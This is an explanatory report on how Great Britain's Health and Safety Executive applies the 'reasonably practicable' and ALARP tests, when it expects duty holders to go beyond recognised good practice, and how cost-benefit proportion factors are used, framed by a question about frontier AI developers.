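# When the UK Health and Safety Executive expects more than good practice, and whether frontier AI is such a case

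## What does British safety law require, and what does HSE mean by good practice?

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. With local authorities, it enforces the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and the regulations under it. The law makes a person or organisation, usually the employer or site operator, responsible for controlling a risk, and HSE calls them the duty holder. Inspectors usually judge whether a duty holder has done enough by comparing its precautions with "good practice", the standards that HSE accepts as meeting the law. HSE treats those standards as a minimum and may expect more where a hazard is large, complex or novel. Whether that expectation suits developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depends first on what the law requires of any employer.

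### The 1974 Act

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is mainly meant to secure the health, safety and welfare of people at work, to protect everyone else from risks created by that work, and to control explosive, flammable and otherwise dangerous substances. Parliament also intended it to gradually replace a set of older statutes with regulations and approved codes of practice.

Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". This includes safe plant and systems of work, safe handling and storage of substances, information, training and supervision, and a safe place and environment to work in. Section 3 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way it runs its business does not expose contractors, visitors, nearby residents or other people outside its employment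 to health or safety risks.

Neither section requires specific precautions, such as a particular guard, valve or training course, and neither is limited to particular industries. They cover risks from the way an employer conducts its undertaking, as well as from its plant, substances and premises. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone was actually in danger.

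Lawyers and regulators call this form of law goal-setting. Parliament sets the result, and the duty holder chooses how to achieve it. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for its new staff, HSE describes this flexibility as a great advantage because duty holders can pick the method that suits them and can innovate. HSE also acknowledges a drawback, which is that duty holders and the regulator must judge whether a given set of precautions is enough.

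A wrong judgement can be a crime, because the Act's general duties are enforced through criminal rather than civil sanctions, as Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*. They credit the Act with part of the fall in deaths at work, from more than 650 a year when it became law to fewer than 200 when they wrote, but accept that other social and economic trends may have helped. Unusually, under section 40 of the Act, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. An employer that cannot explain why it left out a precaution is therefore in a weak position, even if nobody has yet shown that the precaution was worth having.

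### What "reasonably practicable" means

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the 1974 Act, and HSE takes its meaning from a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A colliery timberman died when a hidden defect in the rock caused part of the side of an underground roadway to fall on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every road along which people travelled. An owner that failed to do so was liable unless it proved that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that the side had seemed strong, and that having to support this road would mean having to support every road in every mine, which would cost too much.

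The Court of Appeal found against the Board, which was in effect relying on a calculation that nobody had made. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2017), a community interest company, more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support, and the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this one as well.

Lord Justice Asquith said that in that calculation the owner should have weighed the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner must do this before an accident, and may leave out a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

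A mine owner won under this test in *Marshall v Gotham Co* (1954). A roof fall had killed a gypsum miner after a rare geological fault that no known method could detect. Props would have brought considerable trouble and expense across the whole mine and given only partial protection against a danger that had not appeared there for 20 years. The House of Lords held that it was not reasonably practicable to use them.

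HSE, in the *Principles and guidelines* it wrote for its inspectors, interprets gross disproportion as a bias on the side of safety. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure when its benefits exceed its costs. Under the Edwards test the duty holder has to adopt the measure unless the costs grossly exceed the benefits, so a precaution that would fail the ordinary analysis can still be compulsory. HSE gives its new staff two extreme examples:

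- Spending £1m to prevent five employees from bruising their knees is obviously grossly disproportionate.
- Spending £1m to prevent a major explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

HSE has no simple formula for the many cases in between, but it treats a duty holder's ability to pay as irrelevant. It says it must give firms a level playing field, so it cannot accept less from a small or struggling company than from a rich one facing the same risk.

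SFAIRP stands for "so far as is reasonably practicable", the wording used in the Act, and ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the phrase risk specialists prefer. HSE considers that both require the same test, but formal legal documents must use whichever phrase appears in the relevant legislation. A risk that is ALARP is not zero. HSE warns its staff that some harm will still occur where duty holders have done everything the law requires, and that inspectors may not insist on every conceivable precaution.

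HSE also distinguishes hazards from risks. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase or asbestos dust. A risk is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with the size of the effect. Duty holders need to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, since every workplace contains more hazards than anyone could formally assess.

All of this is HSE's reading of the law. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP means, and that the courts make the final decision in each case. HSE wrote its ALARP documents for its own staff, and most employers never need to read them. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says they cover what inspectors should expect to see where good practice does not yet exist because the work is unusual, or where there is a risk of disaster, as at petrochemical and nuclear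 installations.

### Good practice

Most employers can do without them because HSE and industry have already answered the question for the commoner hazards. In HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), good practice means standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law, provided the duty holder applies them properly to a case that they fit. They may come from any of these sources:

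- Approved Codes of Practice, which give advice on how to comply with the Act or with particular regulations;
- HSE's own guidance;
- guidance from other government departments;
- standards from national and international bodies, such as British Standards or those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO);
- guidance that a trade federation, professional institution or similar body has agreed for its sector;
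- unwritten practice, if it is well defined and an industry has settled on it.

An approved code carries more legal weight than the rest. Breaking it is not an offence in itself. But if a prosecutor proves that the accused failed to follow a relevant provision, section 17 of the Act, as originally enacted, requires the court to treat the corresponding breach of the law as proved, unless it is satisfied that the accused complied with the law in some other way. HSE also accepts that employers who follow a code's advice are doing enough to comply with the law on the specific matters it covers.

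Everything else on the list counts as good practice only if HSE recognises it. HSE decides by consensus, after discussion with employers, trade unions, trade associations, suppliers and others. The standard has to take account of the risks to individuals and society, the sacrifice and the benefits, and what is technically feasible. It should favour eliminating a hazard, or controlling it at source by engineering, over written procedures and protective equipment, which depend on people behaving correctly every time. Its scope must be clear, so that a duty holder can tell whether it applies. HSE cautions that even a practice universal in an industry may fall short of good practice.

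The rules on hazardous substances show the ordering of controls most clearly. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains that an employer must first try to prevent exposure, by avoiding the substance or using a safer one. If that is not reasonably practicable, the employer turns to containment or ventilation, and only after that to masks and gloves.

Following good practice is usually enough because the people who established the standard have already done the weighing that the Coal Board's officials neglected. They considered the risk, the cost, the feasibility of the controls and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A firm that adopts the standard need not repeat the exercise, although HSE adds that the firm's legal duty remains. For example, if good practice for a machine is a fixed guard over the moving parts, the guard must be there even if the machine runs for only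 ten minutes, and an operator cannot argue that such short exposure makes the risk too small to matter.

A duty holder may use an approach other than relevant good practice, but must then satisfy HSE that it controls the risk at least as well. Much of the discussion between inspectors and firms is therefore about which good practice is relevant. Relevant good practice is up to date and fits the activity and its risks. A document that covers only some of a site's risks does not settle what is needed for the rest. Standards can become outdated when new technology makes a better control affordable, or when new knowledge shows that a hazard is more or less serious than people thought. If the hazard is less serious, HSE will accept a relaxation. Current good practice is the starting point for a new installation. The owner of an existing installation must compare it with the current standard and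 upgrade it as far as is reasonably practicable, which may mean a partial improvement where a full one would be grossly disproportionate.

HSE distinguishes good practice from best practice, which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. Some organisations adopt such a standard because they want to lead their field or have promised it to their staff. HSE instructs inspectors not to enforce it until HSE itself has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. A company that has been exceeding the minimum may drop back to it. The guidance does give best practice one use, suggesting that designers of new plant compare their plans with the safety levels that the best existing designs have achieved. The distinction protects firms from being legally required to match their most cautious competitor, so the voluntary commitments of a few leading companies do not, by themselves, set a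 legal minimum for an industry.

HSE does not consider good practice sufficient in every case. Its main example of where more may be necessary is a high-hazard situation that falls partly outside the scope of any code.

### The three regions of risk

Behind these rules is a general picture of how much risk society will put up with. HSE first published it in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended it to all workplace hazards in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The picture is a triangle, widest at the top where the risk is greatest, which HSE divides into three regions. For the risk of death to an individual it suggests numerical boundaries:

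| Region | Risk of death to an individual per year | HSE's position |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity cannot go on, whatever its benefits, unless the duty holder reduces the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | People will live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, if the duty holder assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it |
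| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million, for workers and public alike | HSE will not usually ask for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

The public limit is ten times stricter because it applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when people are willing to live with it in return for certain benefits, even if they are not content with it, and are confident that somebody is controlling it properly.

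The upper limits are far above the actual risks in most industries. In 1999/2000 the annual rate of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", and it offers all its numerical limits as guidelines to be read with common sense. A firm cannot defend a missing precaution by showing that its workers face a risk of only 1 in 5,000, because that risk falls in the middle region, where the ALARP duty applies in full. HSE also expects good practice as a minimum, whatever the calculated risk.

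Individual risk can also miss what worries people most. A plant beside a housing estate might add very little to each resident's annual risk of death, yet could kill dozens of them in one night. HSE calls this societal risk and assesses it separately. For a single major industrial site, it treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE notes that it may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

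### Two regimes for major hazards

The general duties were not enough for industries that could cause that kind of accident, so two sets of regulations require operators to set out their case in writing. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) apply to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances, mostly chemical plants but also some storage depots, explosives sites and nuclear sites. Every operator has a duty to take "all measures necessary" to stop major accidents from happening, and to reduce the harm to people and the environment if one does. HSE regards this duty as equivalent to the ALARP duty where people are at risk. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* sets out two tiers. Lower-tier operators must write a major accident prevention policy. Upper-tier operators, which hold larger quantities, must also keep an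 emergency plan and submit a safety report, which they must review at least every five years. The report describes the possible accident scenarios, their likelihood or the conditions that could bring them about, and the measures against them. HSE, or the Office for Nuclear Regulation at nuclear sites, examines the reports jointly with the environmental regulator. The two regulators must prohibit a site from operating if there is evidence that its precautions are seriously deficient.

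Offshore oil and gas has its own version, in which the document is called a safety case. The current regulations came into force on 19 July 2015 and cover operations in the territorial sea around Great Britain and on the designated parts of the UK continental shelf, according to HSE's guidance on them (2015). The duties fall on licensees, installation operators and owners, and well operators. The industry body Oil & Gas UK says in *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* that the primary aim is to reduce the risks from major accident hazards to the offshore workforce, and that a further aim is to better protect the sea and coast. At the design stage, HSE may reject a safety case if the option it describes does not reduce risks ALARP, or ask the duty holder to consider another option. HSE also says that good practice covering every risk is particularly likely to be missing in these industries.

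## When does HSE say that meeting good practice is not enough?

Several HSE staff documents describe when a duty holder must look beyond good practice. The conditions vary between documents, and HSE has no single list of them.

HSE addresses this question most directly in paragraph 3.7 of its 2003 good practice document. It accepts that following relevant good practice can be sufficient by itself, as when a manufacturer builds equipment to a recognised standard. But it says that good practice alone may not satisfy the law, depending on the level of risk and the complexity of the situation. HSE gives the example of a code that only partly covers a high-hazard situation, meaning one in which a single accident could hurt many people. The duty holder may then need extra controls to make the risk ALARP, and HSE sets out a five-step review for finding them.

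A duty holder in this position has to look for further measures, but the word "may" leaves open that a proper search will find none that are reasonably practicable. The example combines a large hazard with an incomplete code, so it does not show what HSE expects when the hazard is large and the code is complete.

HSE can also expect more than good practice where there is no major hazard. Under paragraph 3.12 of the same document, designers of any new plant should treat current good practice as a starting point and consider whether other options would reduce the risk further. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE tells new staff that good practice alone may not decide a complex case, and that a new technology may have no relevant good practice at all. In these cases, the duty holder should follow any good practice that applies and then consider what more it could do. HSE presumes that the duty holder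 will adopt any further measure it finds, unless a comparison of the risk and the sacrifice rules the measure out.

These conditions fall into four groups, although HSE does not sort them this way. The code may not cover the hazard, the code may be out of date, the consequences may be very large, or people may know too little about the risk. A single site can meet several conditions at once.

### The code does not cover the hazard

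Every written standard has a scope, and accidents can happen outside it, as they did with tower cranes. After several fatal accidents, some of which killed more than one person, HSE carried out experiments on the mechanical failures behind them. Its discussions with the industry also revealed gaps in the safety standards. HSE and the industry agreed on better practice, which led to a revised British Standard code for the safe use of tower cranes. A firm that had followed the earlier edition would still have had a general duty to control the risks it left out.

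A wider gap in guidance concerns risks to people outside the site. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (SPC/Permissioning/39) is an internal circular for HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate (HID), which dealt with major hazards. In it, the directorate told inspectors that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. The remark takes up half a sentence, and the directorate gave no evidence for it and did not say which guidance was inadequate.

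It is still plausible, because the 1974 Act imposes separate duties towards workers and towards everyone else, and inspectors had to judge the two separately. Masks, alarms and training may protect the staff who handle a toxic liquid without protecting a school downwind. The two duties can also conflict. The directorate gave the example of a site that keeps a dangerous substance in drums instead of a bulk tank, which makes its neighbours safer but puts the workers who change the drums at greater risk. A code for tanks or for drums is unlikely to settle which arrangement is better overall.

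Applying good practice to each part of a plant may also not be enough to make the whole plant safe. In its document on design, *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, HSE says that designers of complex and high-hazard facilities should apply good practice to each component and system. They must also consider the risks of the whole facility, because joining separate systems may increase the risk and call for further measures. For example, a reactor, its cooling system and its relief valve may each meet the relevant standard, but the plant is still unsafe if the valve is too small for the reaction that would follow a loss of cooling. HSE adds that integration can also create opportunities to reduce risk.

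This follows from how HSE uses codes. It supports developing codes for items that designers use repeatedly, such as components, equipment and self-contained subsystems. For a facility made up of interdependent systems, or one that could have a major accident, it relies on a written safety case or report. A committee can standardise a valve because there are thousands of similar valves, but it has far fewer comparable examples to draw on when a plant is the only one of its kind.

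HSE accepts that, early in a design, several practices may be in use and people may disagree about which of them counts as good practice. Inspectors then have to examine the design against whatever agreed practice exists, together with general principles such as eliminating a hazard rather than controlling it.

### The code is out of date

HSE says good practice can change because of new technology or new knowledge, but also because an existing control becomes cheaper, management methods improve, or people become less willing to accept the risk that the old standard leaves. HSE keeps the practices it has recognised under review, and duty holders should also consider whether the good practice they follow is still adequate.

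Outdated standards also help explain why HSE warns duty holders not to rely on a practice just because everyone in their industry uses it. If every firm in a sector follows the same outdated method, each can cite the others to justify it, even though none has weighed the risk against the cost of a better method.

Welding shows how new knowledge can make an existing control inadequate. Welders and their employers had long known that fume could cause asthma and "metal fume fever", and that fume from stainless steel could cause cancer. In 2018 the International Agency for Research on Cancer produced evidence that fume from low-carbon steel could cause cancer too. HSE responded with a safety alert, updated guidance and a campaign of inspections. An employer whose ventilation had seemed adequate for low-carbon steel could now need better controls, although nothing in its workshop had changed.

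Drawing on their work as consultants who help operators make their case to the regulator, Rushton and Finch point out in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (2018) that the designers of many existing plants never wrote down why they thought the plant was safe. The present operator must therefore infer those reasons from the equipment and procedures, and then show that the original judgement was sound. It must also show that later changes in staff, plant, technology and prices do not justify different measures, and compliance with the code in force when the plant was designed does not show this.

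For new plants, HSE expects standards to rise over time. The design stage offers the most scope for reducing risk, since changing a design on paper avoids the extra cost of refitting a working plant. In the design document, HSE expects a new facility to pose no greater risk than the best existing practice achieves for comparable functions. HSE could therefore object to a design that only just meets the current code, even if the code is sound.

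### The consequences could be very large

An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 workers and caused extensive damage beyond the site. Rushton and Finch recount that the disaster led to an expert committee whose proposals strongly influenced the first European directive on major accident hazards. COMAH implements most of that directive's current successor. HSE says it treats such events specially partly because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE also demands more rigorous arguments from duty holders as the initial risk rises.

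A second HID circular, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (SPC/Permissioning/37), came close to setting a threshold for this. Inspectors would accept relevant good practice as "all measures necessary" if the site's societal risk was broadly acceptable, allowing for uncertainty, and no person or group faced a relatively high individual risk that was not ALARP. If the risk to individuals fell in the middle region of HSE's triangle, the operator had to make a case specific to its site, even if it followed every relevant code. The higher the risk, the more thorough that case had to be.

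Inspectors had quick methods for estimating societal risk, including one for common substances such as chlorine. If the result was low enough, HSE might be satisfied that nothing further was necessary. The circular included a warning that these estimates could be very uncertain and were only an indication of the level of risk.

Consultants have read the requirement more leniently. Rushton and Finch write that if recognised good practice covers the full scope of an activity, searching for additional measures may be disproportionate. In their view, an operator's written case can be as short as two claims: that good practice covers the whole activity, and that the operator is following it. The COMAH circular would have required more from a site whose risks remained in the middle region. Paragraph 3.7 is compatible with either reading, because its example involves an incomplete code.

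The disagreement probably affects few sites. HSE thinks good practice is particularly likely to leave some risks uncovered in the industries that must produce safety cases, so an operator there will seldom be able to make the first of those two claims. It still matters in principle. If the lenient reading is right, an operator with a sufficiently complete code to follow can stop looking for further measures at any level of hazard, whereas on HSE's stricter reading the size of the remaining risk is a reason to keep looking.

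HSE was less strict about enforcement. In the COMAH circular, it told inspectors that its policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the risk was "purely societally based". Operators should take low-cost or reasonable-cost measures voluntarily, and might make larger reductions when replacing old plant. Under the general HID circular, however, operators had to implement a measure if either individual or societal risk showed it to be reasonably practicable. The two instructions are consistent only if HSE considered such measures legally necessary but chose not to compel them, and even that is hard to reconcile with describing them as voluntary.

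### Too little is known about the risk

New technology is HSE's standard example of a case without relevant good practice. HSE describes Great Britain's first injection test for carbon capture and storage, which collects carbon dioxide from power stations or factories and puts it permanently underground. The operator used a converted offshore gas platform to inject carbon dioxide into a depleted gas reservoir under the North Sea. An HSE team from several disciplines advised the operator on what the regulator would expect and inspected the work onshore and offshore, but the operator was responsible for finding its own safety solutions.

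Much of the equipment was familiar, and offshore operators have long experience of gas platforms. This operator put them to a new use, and the test was partly meant to find out whether depleted reservoirs could store carbon dioxide. The case fits the instruction to follow good practice as far as it applies and then work out what else is necessary. HSE is also keeping the legislation under review as the industry develops, since it may also be uncertain whether the existing regulations are suitable.

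HSE observes that the greatest uncertainties generally concern events that are less likely but more harmful. An employer can estimate how often people fall from ladders by counting past falls, but nobody can estimate the frequency of a plant's worst possible explosion that way. HSE therefore takes a precautionary approach, which makes further measures more likely where the uncertainty is great.

HSE does not define "novel" in these documents. It comes closest to defining "complex" when it refers to facilities made up of interdependent systems. An inspector therefore has to decide how unfamiliar a technology must be before existing codes stop being a reliable guide, and a duty holder can reasonably dispute that decision.

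### What inspectors may not demand

These triggers could justify almost any demand if nothing limited them. HSE warns new staff against four "fallacies" about ALARP:

- **Standards must rise continually.** Duty holders should review new controls from time to time, but need adopt one only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE seeks continual improvement too, but treats it as a separate exercise from deciding whether a risk is ALARP.
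- **A high standard that a few employers have adopted is ALARP.** This is best practice, which inspectors should not enforce until HSE has recognised it as good practice.
- **HSE can insist on every possible control.** Inspectors may be tempted to add one protective barrier after another, which HSE calls the "belt and braces" approach. They can require a barrier only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate.
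- **There will be no accidents or ill health.** Some risk remains for as long as the activity continues.

HSE's document on design is hard to reconcile with the rule about a few employers' high standards. Where some duty holders achieve a higher standard, HSE considers it reasonable for inspectors to challenge others doing similar work on whether that standard is now, in effect, good practice. The two passages agree on a narrow reading, because an inspector may raise the question but may not enforce the standard until HSE has evaluated it.

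A competitor that already operates a safer plant has shown that the safer plant is feasible. The competitor's choice does not bind other firms, but the accused in a prosecution must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A firm that rejects the competitor's standard therefore needs a good argument about cost or about differences between the sites.

The document is more demanding about new major hazard plants. When the duty holder chooses between design concepts, it should compare its choice with best practice and confirm that the remaining risk is no greater than at the best existing installations with comparable functions. It may use different equipment to reach that level of risk. For these projects, HSE comes close to treating a few firms' high standard as a minimum. The passage is still guidance to staff, so an operator could argue in court that matching the best plant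 would be grossly disproportionate.

The HID circulars were also stricter than the advice to new staff. In the general circular, HSE expected operators to introduce new technology unless they could "unequivocally" demonstrate gross disproportion, a word that the introduction for new staff doesn't use. The circular also described any relaxation of existing controls as exceptional, whereas the introduction says HSE should accept one if evidence shows that a hazard is significantly less serious than people thought. Both apply the same legal test, but an operator would have had to prove more to a major hazards inspector.

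Under that circular, however, the risks were ALARP if neither the inspector nor the operator could identify a further measure that seemed reasonable at first sight. An inspector who suspected that a site could be safer therefore had to be able to suggest such a measure.

European product law sets essential health and safety requirements for the design of some plant and equipment. HSE treats these as the maximum standard that inspectors can enforce for a given use. Inspectors can ask for more only if they show that the use falls outside the requirements or that the requirements no longer represent the state of the art. The document predates Britain's departure from the European Union, and its procedure for dealing with a deficient requirement includes informing the European Commission.

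The other limit applies when a firm could not achieve the "very essence" of its business without a particular design. HSE says that, depending on the legal context and the circumstances, it could not then stop the business by rejecting the design, and could only ask how to make the design's risks ALARP. HSE expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways.

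### How current is the guidance?

All these documents are instructions or explanations for HSE staff, and none has the special legal status of an approved code of practice. Several are more than 20 years old. In an update dated 30 June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which it published in 2001 and changed slightly in 2003. It now calls the earlier guidelines "historical" and refers readers to the National Archives for them.

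HSE has also archived *Reducing risks, protecting people*, but it is turning the book's framework for judging tolerable risk into web pages and says it does not intend to change the principles. HSE confirms in its description of how it regulates that it still relies on them. It has said nothing similar about the ALARP guidelines. Anyone who cites paragraph 3.7 today is citing HSE's 2003 view of the law, which HSE has neither rejected nor finished reviewing. The duties in the 1974 Act do not depend on that review.

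The two HID circulars have even weaker status because HSE has withdrawn them. It has not said publicly when or why. Both pages give 30 January 2026 as their update date, but that could be the date of a later edit. An older, undated list, HSE's *HID Semi Permanent Circulars*, includes both without any sign of withdrawal. The current list, HSE's *Semi permanent circulars*, marks them as withdrawn and held in the National Archives.

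Under its retention policy, HSE generally archives circulars after six years. That may explain why the two documents are in the archive, but not why HSE withdrew them, because lower-numbered circulars on the same list are not marked as withdrawn. The withdrawal is not evidence that HSE has abandoned the ideas in them, some of which also appear in its general guidance. The idea that good practice is enough only below a certain level of remaining risk is harder to find elsewhere, so its current status is doubtful.

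HSE names no replacement for either circular. Its *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists a general entry on ALARP and a manual for inspectors who assess safety reports, but presents neither as a replacement. The nearest thing to new guidance comes from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, in which industry and regulators work together. Neilson and Nicholls explain in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* (2021) that trade associations asked HSE in 2020 to clarify what it expected from risk assessments. Neilson headed major hazard risk assessment at HSE, and Nicholls ran a safety consultancy, RAS.

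They attribute some poor assessments to a lack of guidance for the sector. For example, some operators had proposed to calculate the risk to the most exposed worker and then divide it by the number of shifts or teams, reasoning that each person was present only part of the time. Operators had also often mistaken *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which describes how HSE regulates, for industry guidance. *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, an article by RAS in Chemical Industry Journal, adds that the regulators' own enforcement had been inconsistent. RAS helped to develop the new guideline, so it had an interest in showing that one was needed, but HSE took part in the same project.

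The guideline is meant for all of Britain's COMAH sites, of which there are more than 700 (Owens, 2025, in *CATCH Major Hazards Network*). A draft was open for comment until 27 February 2026, and Neilson and Nicholls said publication was planned for the first half of 2026. The method they outline keeps the order of the older guidance. An operator must first meet relevant good practice, or develop its controls from first principles where none exists, and show that the overall risk is tolerable. It then lists further measures for each accident scenario and tests whether they are reasonably practicable.

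## How does a duty holder decide which further measures to take?

That order of work is much older than the draft guideline. In paragraph 3.8 of its 2003 good practice document, HSE gives five steps for a duty holder whose risks may need more than good practice:

1. Review the accident scenarios and the arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating them.
2. Identify which good practice is relevant.
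3. Comply with that good practice as far as it applies.
4. Ask whether any other measures would be effective in reducing the risk further.
5. Work out which of those measures are reasonably practicable, and implement them.

The list leaves out how thoroughly to search for extra measures and how to weigh their cost, which HSE covers in other documents, including the two withdrawn HID circulars.

### Finding the measures

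The review of accident scenarios has to cover the whole site. In its principles for inspectors, HSE warns against considering only one hazard, one period or one location at a time, because a partial view can hide the total risk to one person. The duty holder should then also consider each location separately. For example, gas detectors might cost too much to fit across the entire site but be reasonably practicable beside the one tank next to the canteen.

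The review must include accidents started by events the firm cannot control, such as earthquakes, if the firm could limit the consequences. The worse those consequences would be, the more unlikely the events the firm must consider. HSE also wants the risk worked out for hypothetical people, such as a healthy worker who spends exactly 40 hours a week with the hazard, or a child who is always at home in the house nearest the site. A firm therefore cannot lower its figures by pointing out that the present neighbours are often away.

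A large chemical site has more possible accidents than anyone can analyse in detail. In the withdrawn COMAH circular, HSE described how some operators mapped their dangerous substances and the people nearby, listed every possible major accident, and chose a representative set to study closely. They estimated the frequency and casualties of each accident in the set. They then took the most frequent accidents within a band of severity, looked for measures beyond good practice, and worked down to the less severe bands. HSE accepted that an operator might deal with the representative accidents first and the rest before its next safety report was due.

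Duty holders first comply with relevant good practice, then weigh extra measures. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which is still on its website, does not allow them to use a comparison of costs and benefits to argue for anything less effective than relevant good practice.

The COMAH circular had a shorter version of the last two steps, in which the operator had to answer two questions about its major accident scenarios: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

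A duty holder answers the question of what more it could do by listing possible measures. HSE expected almost every operator to list something, because there would be nothing left to do short of shutting the plant down completely in only a minority of cases. It had one database of risk reduction measures prepared for inspectors and another of their costs, so an inspector could check whether an operator had missed anything. A proper list includes measures that the operator expects to reject, because cost is not relevant to this question.

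The operator then needs a reason for each measure it has not taken. The reason can be in words when the risk is lower, but HSE may expect figures when it is higher. The operator must implement any measure that looks reasonable on engineering grounds, unless its reason for not doing so amounts to gross disproportion. The National Coal Board lost the Edwards case largely because it could not give such a reason.

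### Starting from the safest design

A firm that is still designing its plant can instead start with the safest practicable option, as HSE recommends in its document on design. The firm should choose that option unless it can show that it is not reasonably practicable, and then apply the same test to the next safest, and so on. It therefore has to justify each move to a less safe option, rather than each safeguard it adds to the cheapest plant.

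By working down the list, the firm can also see where cost or risk changes sharply between neighbouring options. If the second safest design costs half as much as the safest and is only slightly riskier, the firm has a strong argument for choosing it. If the third saves little more and doubles the risk, the firm should probably stop at the second. HSE imposes no explicit general duty to record the options, but finds it difficult to see how a firm could show that its risks are ALARP without referring to the options it rejected.

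The comparison covers the plant's whole life, from construction to decommissioning, and a firm may accept more risk at one stage if that gives the safest result overall. It also considers the plant's purpose, so HSE may have to accept a process that uses intrinsically more dangerous components if no others will make the product.

If several options pass the test, HSE's principles require the option, or combination of options, that leaves the lowest risk. HSE says the words "as low as reasonably practicable" prevent it from accepting a less protective option just because it is significantly cheaper.

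### What counts as sacrifice

A firm could count almost any inconvenience under the courts' phrase "money, time or trouble", so HSE has narrowed what counts. A firm may include the cost of installing, operating and maintaining a measure, training people to use it, and any lasting loss of productivity, such as when a new guard slows a machine. It may count only what is necessary and sufficient to reduce the risk, so it cannot use the price of a deluxe version to argue that a safeguard is unreasonable.

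HSE lets a firm count the cost of lost production when it has to shut down solely to install the measure, but expects it to use planned maintenance periods where it can. If the firm only postpones production, it counts the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs. For example, an oil company can still sell the oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform.

If a measure lowers running costs or makes damage to the plant less likely, the firm must subtract those savings from the measure's cost when it calculates the sacrifice. Costs to other parties, such as members of the public, do not count towards the firm's sacrifice. Neither the firm's ability to pay nor the financial viability of its project is relevant. HSE does not require a firm to include the damage that a disaster would do to its reputation, share price or customer base, though it observes that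 these often strongly influence decisions to buy safer technology.

The benefits of a measure include the deaths, injuries and illnesses it would prevent among workers and the public and, where COMAH applies, the environmental damage it would prevent. The firm may add the avoided cost of emergency services, evacuation and decontamination. It must also count every risk that the measure reduces, so the benefits of a ventilation system bought to prevent explosions include protecting workers' lungs.

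A safety measure can move risk from one group of people to another. If the new risk comes from the same hazard, HSE expects the firm to subtract the new harm from the measure's benefit. For example, extractor fans that clear fumes from a workshop may blow them towards the neighbours, so the firm should count the benefit to the workers minus the harm to the neighbours. If the new risk comes from a different hazard, the firm has to control it separately. HSE's example is scaffold fans, which catch falling objects. They protect passers-by, but the scaffolders who fit them could fall. The firm should fit the fans and make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable. It should leave the fans off only if the risk to the scaffolders, properly controlled, would still exceed the properly controlled risk to the public.

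### The proportion factor

HSE does not expect detailed calculations for most decisions. But it tells new staff that, for high hazards and for complex or novel situations, it builds on good practice with more formal techniques, including cost-benefit analysis. This analysis divides the cost of a measure by the money value of the harm it prevents. The result is called the proportion factor, or the disproportion factor in some HSE documents.

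An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would limit the ratio of costs to benefits to 1. The ALARP test sets a higher limit, and HSE believes that the limit should rise with the risk, though it admits that no authoritative case law settles this. HSE has no official formula for the limit. It says that the parties must argue what the limit should be in light of all the circumstances, perhaps by looking at what firms facing similar hazards have accepted.

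HSE's inspectors have nevertheless used working values:

| Where the values appear | Status | Values |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's cost-benefit principles | Still published | Nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public |
| HSE's cost-benefit checklist | Still published | From 1 upwards; more than 10 is "unlikely" in its example of an explosion |
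| HSE's general HID circular | Withdrawn | At least 1, and possibly at least 2, near the broadly acceptable region; at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk |
| HSE's COMAH circular | Withdrawn | At least 1 in the middle region; a suggested upper value of 10 |

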